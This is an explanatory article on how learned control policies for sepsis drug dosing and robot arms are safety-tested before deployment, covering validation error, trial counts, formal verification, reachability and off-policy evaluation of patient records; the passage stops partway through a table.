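# Safety testing of learned control policies before deployment in healthcare and robotics

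## Learned control policies and what a safety test has to show

A control policy is a rule that a system applies at every step to choose an action based on what it observes. Engineers write some policies by hand, such as the ones thermostats use. A computer learns a policy by fitting it to records of what people did or by improving it through trial and error in a simulator. Researchers have trained policies to choose drug doses, adjust ventilators and move robot arms. Before anyone uses a learned policy on a patient or next to a worker, someone has to decide what evidence of safety is needed and whether the policy is safe enough.

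### A dosing policy and a robot arm

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. When blood pressure falls, clinicians raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. If fluids alone can no longer maintain blood pressure, the patient is in septic shock, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports hospital mortality above 40% at that stage. Clinicians still disagree about how to balance the two treatments. Excess fluid collects in the tissues and can damage more organs.

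*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) treats this as a problem for reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to maximise a numerical reward summed over many steps. The *state* is the summary of the patient that the policy receives every four hours, drawn from 47 features such as vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is a dose of fluid together with a dose of vasopressor, each at one of five levels, which gives the policy 25 options. The *reward* is a number given after each step. Here it is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if not. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, in this case one patient's stay, and the *return* is the total reward over the episode. The *behaviour policy* is the unwritten decision rule followed by the clinicians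 who treated these patients.

Later studies have largely kept this design, including the one behind the AI Clinician, the best-known policy of this kind. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) describes the usual form, which has at most 18 four-hour steps and uses death within 90 days as the outcome.

The second example is a robot arm that picks up parts from a bench where a person is also working. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) describes a real arm, a cheap one with six joints, that has to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The state consists of images from two cameras and the positions of the six joints. The actions are commands to those joints, and an episode lasts at most 30 seconds. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) scores a robot episode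 with a return of +1 for success and −1 for failure. Cowling's policies are instead trained without any reward, to copy the actions that a human operator took in recorded demonstrations. Nobody shared the bench with Cowling's arm, but the same policy could hurt someone who did.

### Why a policy is harder to test than a predictor

A model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone is broken does not affect the next X-ray it receives. A tester can therefore run it on a thousand images not used in training, count the errors, and expect roughly the same error rate on the next thousand from the same clinic. A dosing policy, however, affects the conditions it must later respond to, because giving a patient too much fluid at noon changes the patient's state at four o'clock.

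*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how one mistake by a learned policy can lead to many more, a problem called *compounding error*. Suppose a policy imitates an expert and errs with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations the expert would have reached. If errors did not affect later steps, the policy would make Tε mistakes on average over T steps. But a single error can take the policy into a situation that no demonstration contains, where it may err at every remaining step. Each of the T steps therefore has a probability ε of causing up to T mistakes, and the expected total can reach T²ε. For a dosing policy with 18 steps and an error rate of 1%, Tε is 0.18 mistakes and T²ε is 3.24. A robot arm that chooses an action 30 times a second takes 900 steps in half a minute.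 With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, Tε is 0.09 mistakes and T²ε is 81.

The larger figure is a worst case, but some problems reach it. To reduce these mistakes, Ross and colleagues proposed letting the policy run, asking the expert what to do in the situations it gets into, and retraining on the answers. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert can recover from them. They tested this method on two video games, a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where a crash harms no one.

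The theoretical results are worse for robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous, as joint movements are, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even in systems that damp out disturbances by themselves, if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this growth, as can policies trained on sufficiently varied demonstrations. Performance in a short test may therefore be a poor guide to performance on a long task.

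*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained or tested and those in which it is used. An X-ray model encounters it when the clinic buys a new scanner. A policy can encounter this kind of shift too, but its own actions also cause further shift. Zhao (2026) concludes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that, in medicine, the further a policy departs from past practice, the more of it remains untested.

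Delayed outcomes add to the difficulty. The dosing policy makes up to 18 decisions, but the record then shows only whether the patient lived or died. It doesn't link a death to the dose at hour 12 rather than the dose at hour 40. Blood pressure responds sooner, but Gottesman and colleagues caution that such short-term goals may not track survival.

Records of past actions do not show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. An X-ray archive can include the right answer for every image, but a hospital archive contains only the treatments clinicians gave and what happened next. When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard learning algorithm to such an archive, the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The archive held no comparable patients who went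 without treatment, so it contained no evidence against minimal treatment. Researchers say that such data lack *support* for the action, meaning that they do not contain the situations and actions that the new policy would produce. A robotics laboratory can reset a task and try another movement, but an intensive care unit cannot return a patient to an earlier condition to try another treatment.

### Low error, and an arm that never moves

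The easiest way to test an imitation policy is to treat it as a predictor. The developer holds back some demonstrations, runs the policy on each recorded moment, and measures how far its predicted actions are from the operator's. This gives a validation loss without using robot time. Agia warns that imitation loss does not always reflect how a policy performs in closed loop, where its own actions determine its next inputs, but the dissertation includes no measurements of this.

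Cowling tested whether a policy's action error on held-out demonstrations predicts its success on a robot arm. He trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Two of the four were vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. He scored 82 trained versions on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with 930 runs on the arm. Across the five training set-ups with 200 demonstrations, those with higher error tended to succeed more often. The rank correlation between action error and success was +0.90, where a useful measure would come close to −1. The set-up with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs.

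The arm never left its rest position in 96% of that set-up's runs. Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the operator moved the arm in every one. Staying still even improves the validation score slightly, because it matches the idle frames at the start of many recordings. When Cowling removed these idle openings from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, while the validation scores looked slightly worse.

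Part of the inverted ranking is an artefact, because he scored the policies over different lengths of future movement. One pair, the two vision-language-action models, can be compared directly. Their errors were nearly equal, 4.98 and 5.11, yet one succeeded in 38% of its runs and the other in 73%. Almost all of the difference in success rates came from runs in which the arm did not start.

Validation error can still be informative. Among runs in which the weaker of those two models did start, error predicted success well, with a correlation of −0.81. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, compared 27 policies in simulation and found a correlation of −0.61 for ordinary validation error. It strengthened to −0.87 when they counted errors mainly at critical moments such as the grasp and aligned the predictions with the way the robot executes them. In Cowling's study,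 error fell and success rose with more demonstrations, but in Huang's, policies with lower ordinary error tended to succeed less often when only the amount of training data varied. Cowling tested one task on one arm, in dimmer light than in the demonstrations, so neither pattern looks like a general rule. Validation error can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it cannot show that the arm will do its job, and neither study measured whether an arm would hit anyone.

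### What an average hides

Running the policy for real and averaging the results removes that blind spot and leaves others. A safety test has to establish how bad the worst case is, for whom the policy fails, and how sure anyone can be of either answer. Suppose a hospital compares 1,000 septic patients under usual care with 1,000 similar patients under the dosing policy, and gets these (invented) results:

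| Patients in each arm | Deaths, usual care | Deaths, dosing policy |
|---|---|---|
| 900 without kidney disease | 180 | 150 |
| 100 with kidney disease | 30 | 40 |
| All 1,000 | 210 | 190 |

Suppose mortality falls from 21% under usual care to 19% under the policy, but rises from 30% to 40% among patients with kidney disease. The overall figure obscures this increase because most patients don't have kidney disease. Suppose also that the policy caused four of the 190 deaths in its arm by continuing to increase fluids for twelve hours while the patients' lungs were filling. Overall mortality doesn't distinguish these deaths from ones that no treatment could have prevented. The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from about 55 fewer deaths per thousand to 15 more, so the policy may be worse than usual care. The increase among kidney patients could also be due to chance.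 There are only 100 of them in each arm, and the interval runs from 3 fewer deaths per hundred to 23 more.

The training procedure also adds uncertainty. Gottesman and colleagues repeated one simple method on the same sepsis data, changing only the random starting point of the step that sorts patients into groups. The resulting policies matched the original policy on just 26% of treatment choices.

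The robot's return is even cruder. An arm that succeeds in 98 of 100 episodes averages 0.96 on the +1/−1 scale, whether it dropped the part or struck a hand in the other two. To distinguish these cases, a tester has to define the dangerous failure separately and estimate its *failure probability*, which is the chance that an episode ends in that failure under a stated distribution of operating conditions.

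### How many clean trials it takes

A run of trials without a failure does not show that the failure probability is zero. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends this formula for small medical studies. When n is above 30, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation called the *rule of three*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting complication rates of zero.

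To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the tester would then need about 47,000 trials. The 1 in 10,000 target is modest, because a robot arm that makes 1,000 picks a day would still fail about every ten days at that rate.

With 30-second episodes, 30,000 trials take 250 hours of motion, not counting the time to reset the bench. Ten runs without a failure, the usual number for one trained version in Cowling's study, would leave a failure rate of 26% possible. A test of 30,000 trials would be harder to run in medicine. The AI Clinician's developers trained it on 17,083 patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, so the test would need nearly twice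 as many patients as the training did. Failure would also have to mean a specific error, such as a vasopressor dose above a stated limit, rather than death, because many septic patients die under any treatment.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the policy stays the same throughout. Thirty thousand picks from the same ten spots on the bench only test the policy at those spots, and the count has to restart from zero if the policy is retrained. The rule also applies to each subgroup separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If left-handed workers take part in 1% of the arm's 30,000 clean trials, their 300 trials support a bound of only 1 in 100.

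### The Evidence Ladder

Nobody will expose 30,000 patients to an untried dosing policy to find out whether it is dangerous. Weaker evidence that is easier to gather has to come first, and Zhao proposes ordering it as a ladder of six rungs, in which the higher rungs depend on the lower ones and do not replace them.

| Rung | Question | For the dosing policy, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem on paper match the clinical one? | Clinicians review the four-hour steps, the 25 doses and the choice of survival as reward |
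| Identification | Can past records support the comparison at all? | Analysts check whether similar patients ever received the doses that the policy would choose |
| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve expected outcomes? | Analysts apply several methods of off-policy evaluation and report the uncertainty of each |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible change? | Analysts vary the reward, the mix of patients and the hospital's practice |
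| Prospective study | Does the policy help in real use? | The hospital runs a silent trial, then a controlled one |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Staff monitor doses, outcomes and overrides, and can withdraw the policy |

*Off-policy evaluation*, on the third rung, uses data collected under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. A *silent trial* runs the system on live data without letting its outputs affect anyone.

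Zhao's central claim is that a good score on historical data (the third rung) is not evidence that a policy will improve care (the fifth). The score rests on assumptions about why clinicians acted as they did. It also leaves out how doctors respond once the policy is in use on a ward, where they may ignore its advice, tire of its alerts or change their own habits. Zhao still sees uses for retrospective work, such as discarding policies that the records cannot support. He also wants stronger evidence for actions that are more immediate and harder to reverse.

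The ladder comes from one author's narrative review and is an argument about evidence, not an empirical finding. Work on sepsis supports it so far. Spear and colleagues applied a standard check for hidden bias to the usual sepsis design and concluded that the existing studies cannot be considered statistically robust, which puts even the second rung in doubt. At the fifth rung, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* identifies the lack of prospective randomised trials as a major barrier to using "AI clinicians" at the bedside.

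Zhao wrote for medicine, and a robot arm goes through the stages of testing in a different order. Its developers can run physical trials from the first day, because the bench is empty and only the ball is at risk. Once a person sits at the bench, the developers are in much the same position as the hospital, because they cannot let the arm hit people to count how often it does.

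## Mathematical proofs about a policy's worst case

*Formal verification* can rule out a dangerous action without exposing anyone to it. It treats a trained network as a fixed mathematical function and proves a statement about every input in a region, whereas trials cover only the situations that happen to arise. For a dosing policy, the statement might be that the recommended vasopressor dose stays below some limit at every blood pressure between 65 and 90. The region contains infinitely many inputs, so the proof has to cover them all at once.

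### Bounding every output at once

The simplest way to do this is *interval bound propagation*, which replaces each number in the network with a range and works out what range can result at the next step. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take a tiny policy that turns one sensor reading x into one motor command u:

u = ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 2)

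Suppose x can lie anywhere from 1 to 3, and a command u above 1.8 would be dangerous. Then x − 1 lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU doesn't change that range. The other quantity, x − 2, lies between −1 and 1, which ReLU cuts to between 0 and 1. Multiplying by −0.5 gives a range of −0.5 to 0. Adding the lower ends of the two ranges, and then the upper ends, gives a range for u of −0.5 to 2.

The true range of u is 0 to 1.5. As x goes from 1 to 2, the second term is zero and u rises from 0 to 1. Beyond 2, u equals 0.5x and rises to 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it bounds each term separately. Its lowest value combines the first term at x = 1 with the second term at x = 3, although x cannot have both values at once.

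A method is *sound* if its bounds always contain the true range. Interval propagation is sound, so an upper bound below 1.8 would have proved this policy safe. An upper bound of 2 doesn't show whether the policy is safe, and here it is a false alarm. Sampling errs in the opposite direction, since the largest sampled command can be below the true maximum but never above it.

Splitting the input region tightens the bounds, because the two terms have less room to disagree about x:

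| Range of x | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Bounds on u | True range of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.25 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.75 | 1.25 to 1.5 |

The last three rows together cover every x from 1 to 3, and none allows a command above 1.75, which completes the proof. However, the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of ten inputs just once produces 1,024 boxes.

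Better methods keep x in the formulas for as long as possible. When x is between 2 and 3, both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so u simplifies to 0.5x and its exact maximum is 1.5. The leading verification programs combine this idea, called *linear bound propagation*, with splitting.

### From aircraft advisories to image networks

The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes and were exploring replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each aircraft, and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, point out that earlier certification work had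 included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out faulty advice between the tested points.

Each network has 300 ReLUs, each of which either passes its input or blocks it, so a naive proof could have to work through 2³⁰⁰ cases. The Reluplex algorithm splits a ReLU into these two cases only when it cannot resolve it otherwise. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. In about 11 hours of computing, Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. They also found an input for which one network's output differed from the original table, which they expected retraining to fix. The program ran out of time on some properties.

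Current programs settle all 186 of the standard ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes for each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on much larger networks too. These are some of the winning program's, where "settled" means that it either proved the property or found a counterexample:

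| Network | Parameters | Inputs that each problem covers | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | A whole bounded state space with 2 to 6 variables | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One image, each pixel shifted by up to 1/255 of full brightness | 123 of 200 |
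| Object recognition for indoor robots | 466,000–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, for example 0.01 mm | 99 of 100 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | One image, with changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard the proof is. The proofs for the largest network cover only small changes to single photographs, while the proofs that cover a whole state space involve networks of at most 4,000 parameters. None of the benchmarks includes a vision-language-action model like the ones on Cowling's arm.

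Verifiers also have bugs. In the main part of the contest, the winner gave one wrong or unsupported answer and the fourth-placed program gave 94. On the vision transformers, a lower-ranked program reported proofs of all 200 properties. The contest cannot establish whether those extra proofs are correct, because the designers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples. Rounding can also undermine a proof, since many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for each verifier to output a proof that others can check.

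### Proofs about the whole loop

Aircraft could still collide even if a proof shows that the network never advises "clear of conflict" at the wrong moment, because the outcome also depends on how they move after each advisory. Katz and colleagues left that analysis to future work. A closed-loop proof needs equations for how the aircraft, robot or patient behaves, as well as for the network.

One approach starts with a box containing every possible initial state, computes a box containing every state the system could reach one step later under any allowed disturbance, and repeats this to the end of the episode. If no box contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe over that period. Each box is computed from the previous one, so any overestimate accumulates. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce this error by splitting the set of possible states in the middle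 of an episode as well as at its start. The system meets its requirement in eight of their 12 test problems, and their program certified six of those. None of the six programs compared could certify a quadrotor with 12 state variables over 50 steps, though this does not mean that the quadrotor is unsafe.

Reachability analysis can also work backwards to find the states from which a controller can still keep the system safe despite any disturbance within given bounds. Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 centimetres to stop, so it can no longer avoid hitting a hand 5 centimetres ahead. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds all such states by solving a differential equation for the worst future safety margin, assuming the best control and the worst disturbance. Standard solvers do this on a grid. With 100 points per variable,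 two variables need 10,000 grid points and the quadrotor's 12 would need 10²⁴.

Neural networks can estimate the safe set without a grid, but the estimate then has to be checked. Choi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Learning of Safety Certificates*, describe two ways to certify a learned set after training. One simulates the policy for a limited time and uses a bound on how quickly results can change between neighbouring states. They acknowledge that the method is conservative by design and that distribution shift may affect a policy learned offline.

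A *control barrier function* is a formula h(x) that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The condition is that in every safe state some available action satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. At the edge, h is zero and may not shrink at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe. Engineers call this property *forward invariance*.

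For example, if a robot arm must stay at least 0.3 metres from a person who is standing still, h can be the distance beyond 0.3 metres, with α = 2 per second. At 0.5 metres from the person, the arm may approach at up to 0.4 metres per second. At 0.35 metres the limit is 0.1 metres per second, and at 0.3 metres the arm may not move any closer. A filter between the policy and the motors can enforce this condition by making the smallest possible change to any command that would break it. Nobody then has to verify the policy itself, however large it is. But the calculation assumes that the arm can change speed instantly, so for a real arm h has to account for the braking distance.

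### A learned safety estimate on a humanoid

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, applied reachability to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, far too many for grid-based computation. They trained a network in simulation to predict the worst safety signal the robot would later meet under its existing walking policy. The older training method looks one step ahead at a time, so the network is slow to learn which earlier states lead to a fall. Their method looks ahead by a random number of steps, about 100 on average.

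They then ran the network on data from the real robot while they pushed it or threw balls at it. The most important error is to call a state safe when a violation follows. In simulation, the network made this error for 0.21% of states that led to a violation in the balance test and 6.12% in the ball test. On the real robot, the figures were 20.31% and 30.54%, compared with 45.21% and 72.20% for the one-step method.

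These are rates per moment, so they do not mean that three in ten collisions came without warning. In the ball test, the first warning gave an average of 74% of the longest possible notice, but a monitor that constantly raised the alarm would score 100%. The network is a learned predictor and comes with no proof, and its simulation results did little to predict how often it would be wrong on hardware.

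### What a proof takes for granted

A closed-loop proof holds only for the equations it assumes, which the real system may not follow. The mechanics of a robot arm are fairly well understood, but equations for a septic patient would have to predict how blood pressure responds to fluids and vasopressors over many hours, with an error bound that holds for every patient. Without such equations, a proof about the dosing policy can cover its recommendations but not what happens to the patient.

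The disturbance bounds matter just as much. If the engineer assumes that the person at the bench moves a hand towards the arm at no more than 0.5 metres per second, the arm must now retreat at 0.1 metres per second when the distance is 0.5 metres. The guarantee no longer holds if the hand moves faster than the assumed limit. If the engineer allows for 2 metres per second instead, the arm has to back away whenever anyone comes within 1.3 metres, so it can no longer share a bench with a person.

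The stated requirement can also be wrong. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-scored advisory when the other aircraft was far away and slow. They found that this could happen in 35 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. In that case, the program reported a violation and people investigated it. A requirement that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody investigates.

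"Do not hit a person" is an especially hard requirement to state formally for a policy that takes camera images as input, because no formula over pixel values identifies the images that contain a person. An engineer can use a second network to detect people, but then the proof does not account for that network's mistakes. One of the competition's benchmarks avoids this problem for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. It includes a generative network that produces the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen ranges, so it includes rain on the lens only if the generator can produce it.

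### Proving that failures are rare

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, accept most of these objections. They consider it impractical to prove safety in every scenario for robots and vehicles in complex surroundings. They propose instead to prove that the probability of failure, averaged over the scenarios the system will meet, is below a threshold. For aircraft, they cite a threshold of one in a billion per flight hour.

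One approach uses formal verification in the region where it works and statistical methods, such as sampling scenarios, outside it. This could greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a proof covers 99% of an arm's operating conditions and the target is a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The failure rate in the remaining 1% can then be as high as 1 in 100. By the rule of three, about 300 trials from those conditions without a failure are enough, compared with 30,000 for testing alone.

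That calculation assumes that the 99% figure is correct and that the trials represent real use. He and colleagues add three error terms to the measured failure rate, which account for the limited number of samples, the difference between the assumed and real mix of scenarios, and the difference between behaviour in tests and in use. More samples shrink only the first. The other two need separate bounds, and He and colleagues treat finding them as an open research problem. Their proposal is a roadmap and has not yet been used to certify a robot. The threshold is also an average, which can hide failures concentrated in one group.

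### Guarantees from learning theory

Learning theory provides guarantees about the training procedure. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantees. An algorithm has this guarantee if, after a stated number of episodes, it produces a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the simplest setting, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, that number is proportional to SAH³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving ε requires four times as many episodes, and doubling the length of an episode requires eight times as many.

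A policy can satisfy such a guarantee and still be dangerous, because ε limits the shortfall in average reward, not the harm in the worst episode. The simplest setting also lets the algorithm try any action, which no hospital would allow. When a network or another approximation replaces the table of states, the theorems need further assumptions. *Realisability* requires that the algorithm can represent the true values of states and actions exactly. *Bellman completeness* requires that it can also represent the result of every update during learning, and Steier notes that this can rarely be checked in practice.

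A guarantee based on past records depends on support, which is measured by a *concentrability coefficient*. The coefficient grows as the records contain fewer of the situations that the new policy would reach, and a larger coefficient means that the algorithm needs more records. If the records lack situations that the policy relies on, the coefficient is infinite, and no number of records is enough without further assumptions. The sepsis policies that gave minimal treatment to the sickest patients had this problem, and more records of the same clinical practice would not have solved it. Where support is poor, Steier advises collecting more data before deploying the policy.

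## Estimating a treatment policy's effect from past patient records

Hospital archives hold the treatments and outcomes of many thousands of septic patients, and testing a dosing policy on these records puts nobody at risk. But clinicians, not the new policy, chose the doses in those records. Off-policy evaluation tries to correct for this, and most claims about learned treatment policies rely on it. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy only on past records. Of these studies, 45 also tested their policies only on past records, two used a simulator, and three ran a trial with people.

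### Reweighting the patients who happened to match

Some patients in an archive received the doses that the new policy would have chosen. *Importance sampling* lets these patients stand in for everyone else by giving each record a weight:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and b(a|s) is the probability that the clinicians chose it. The estimated value of the policy is Σ wᵢGᵢ / n, where Gᵢ is patient i's return and n is the number of patients.

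Suppose 1,000 patients each had ten treatment decisions, and clinicians had a 50% chance of choosing the new policy's action at each one. If the policy picks one action with certainty at each decision, each ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 when the clinicians agreed with it and 0 when they did not. A record that matches at all ten decisions therefore has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and every other record has a weight of zero. The chance of a full match is 1 in 1,024, so the estimate depends on about one patient. With survival scored as 1 and death as 0, a single match gives an estimated survival rate of 1,024/1,000, or 102.4%, if that patient survived, and 0% if the patient died. There is also a 38% chance that no record matches, which again gives 0%.

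Over many repetitions these absurd figures would average out to the right answer. The estimator is unbiased, provided that the clinicians' probabilities are known and that they sometimes took every action the policy would take. Its variance is the problem. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The estimate can no longer fall outside the range of the observed returns, and it usually varies less. But it has some bias in small samples, which shrinks as the data grow. It helps little in the example above, where it equals the outcome of the one matching patient.

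The *effective sample size* shows how many patients are really contributing:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With one matching record, the effective sample size is 1,024²/1,024² = 1. Reaching 100 would take about 102,400 patients. But if the clinicians had agreed with the policy 90% of the time, about 349 of the original 1,000 records would match throughout, giving an effective sample size of 349. Agreement with past practice therefore matters far more than the number of records. In the usual sepsis design, which has 18 decisions, one record in 262,144 would match throughout if clinicians agreed with the policy half the time.

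The records also don't include the probability that a clinician would choose each treatment, so the analyst has to estimate it. If the estimates are 10% too low at each of ten decisions, the final weight is almost three times its correct value.

### Predicting the outcome one step at a time

*Fitted Q-evaluation* can also learn from patients who matched the policy at only some decisions. It trains a model Q(s, a) to predict the return when a patient in state s receives action a and the new policy makes every later decision. Training repeatedly adjusts the model so that

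Q(s, a) ≈ r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where r is the reward at this step, s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the policy's choice there. The discount factor γ is usually just below 1, which makes later rewards count slightly less. The estimate is the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the patients' first states.

Suppose 60% of patients stabilise after the policy's first dose and 40% get worse. If they then receive the policy's second dose, 90% of the stable patients survive and 50% of those who got worse survive. The expected survival rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. This calculation doesn't require any patient in the archive to have received both doses. In the ten-decision example, the estimate for each step would use data from about 500 patients.

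This lowers the variance but adds a risk of bias. The calculation treats all stable patients alike. Some may have stabilised only after a large volume of fluid that is now collecting in their lungs. If the state omits this, the 90% may not apply to them. The model must also extrapolate to doses that clinicians rarely gave, and any error at one step carries into the estimate for the step before it. A policy trained to pick the actions with the highest predicted returns tends to pick actions whose returns the model overestimates.

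The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, it averages this quantity over the patients:

Q(s, π(s)) + w × (G − Q(s, a))

The bracket is the model's error for the action that the patient actually received. With several decisions, the method corrects for this error at each step. The estimate converges on the right answer if either the model or the estimated clinician probabilities are correct, hence the name. Extreme weights still make the estimate unstable. Suppose that the model predicts 80% survival for everyone in the ten-decision example and the analyst makes one correction per patient. The estimate is then 100.5% if the single matching patient survived and −1.9% if that patient died.

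| Estimator | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | None, if the clinicians' probabilities are known | Extreme in long episodes |
| Weighted importance sampling | Some in small samples | Lower, but still high in long episodes |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Large if the model is wrong or the policy chooses rare actions | Usually low |
| Doubly robust | Small if the model or the probabilities are right | Low with a good model and moderate weights |

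All four estimators assume that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

### The AI Clinician's estimated benefit

The AI Clinician's developers, who published their results in 2018, trained it on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston teaching hospital. A clustering algorithm grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states, and the policy chose one of the 25 dose combinations for each. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99. As a safeguard, the developers excluded actions that clinicians had rarely taken in a given state. They built 500 versions of the policy, used weighted importance sampling to evaluate each on patients held back from training, and kept the version with the highest lower confidence bound.

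They then tested this version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

A value of 84.5 is very high. After discounting over 18 steps, a survivor contributes only 84.3 (100 × 0.99¹⁷). Depending on how long the episodes were, the estimate implies a mortality between zero and about 8%, whereas 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. The policy would have to at least halve mortality by changing the doses of two existing treatments. The developers noted that all efforts over the previous 10 to 15 years to lower sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed.

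The effective sample was probably small. Clinicians gave close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and close to the recommended fluid dose 36% of the time. If these matches were independent, both doses would match at about 21% of steps, and 18 such steps in a row would occur less than once in a trillion records. Real matches cluster, especially in stable patients who would get little treatment from either the clinicians or the policy, but then the estimate relies heavily on the patients who least needed treatment. To keep more records in the calculation, the developers let the policy take its recommended action 99% of the time and any other action the remaining 1%. If that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single mismatch still cuts a record's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal.

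The result also depended on how the developers estimated the clinicians' behaviour. They repeated the evaluation with 500 different estimates, and the policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in only 66.4% of them.

Their other main evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations, and rose as doses went further above or below them. But a patient may receive far more vasopressor than the policy recommends because a doctor can see that the patient is dying. Gottesman and colleagues warned that confounding can make such informal comparisons misleading.

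### Why sicker patients distort the estimate

*Confounding by severity* occurs when sicker patients receive more treatment and are also more likely to die, which makes the treatment look harmful. An analyst can adjust for severity that the records capture, such as blood pressure, but can't adjust directly for signs that the doctor saw and the database doesn't record, such as grey skin.

In an invented example, a drug has no effect. Among 10,000 patients, half are mildly ill and 10% of them die. The other half are severely ill and 40% of them die. The records don't show which group a patient belongs to, but the doctors can tell, and they give the drug to 20% of the mild patients and 80% of the severe ones.

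| | Mildly ill | Severely ill | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
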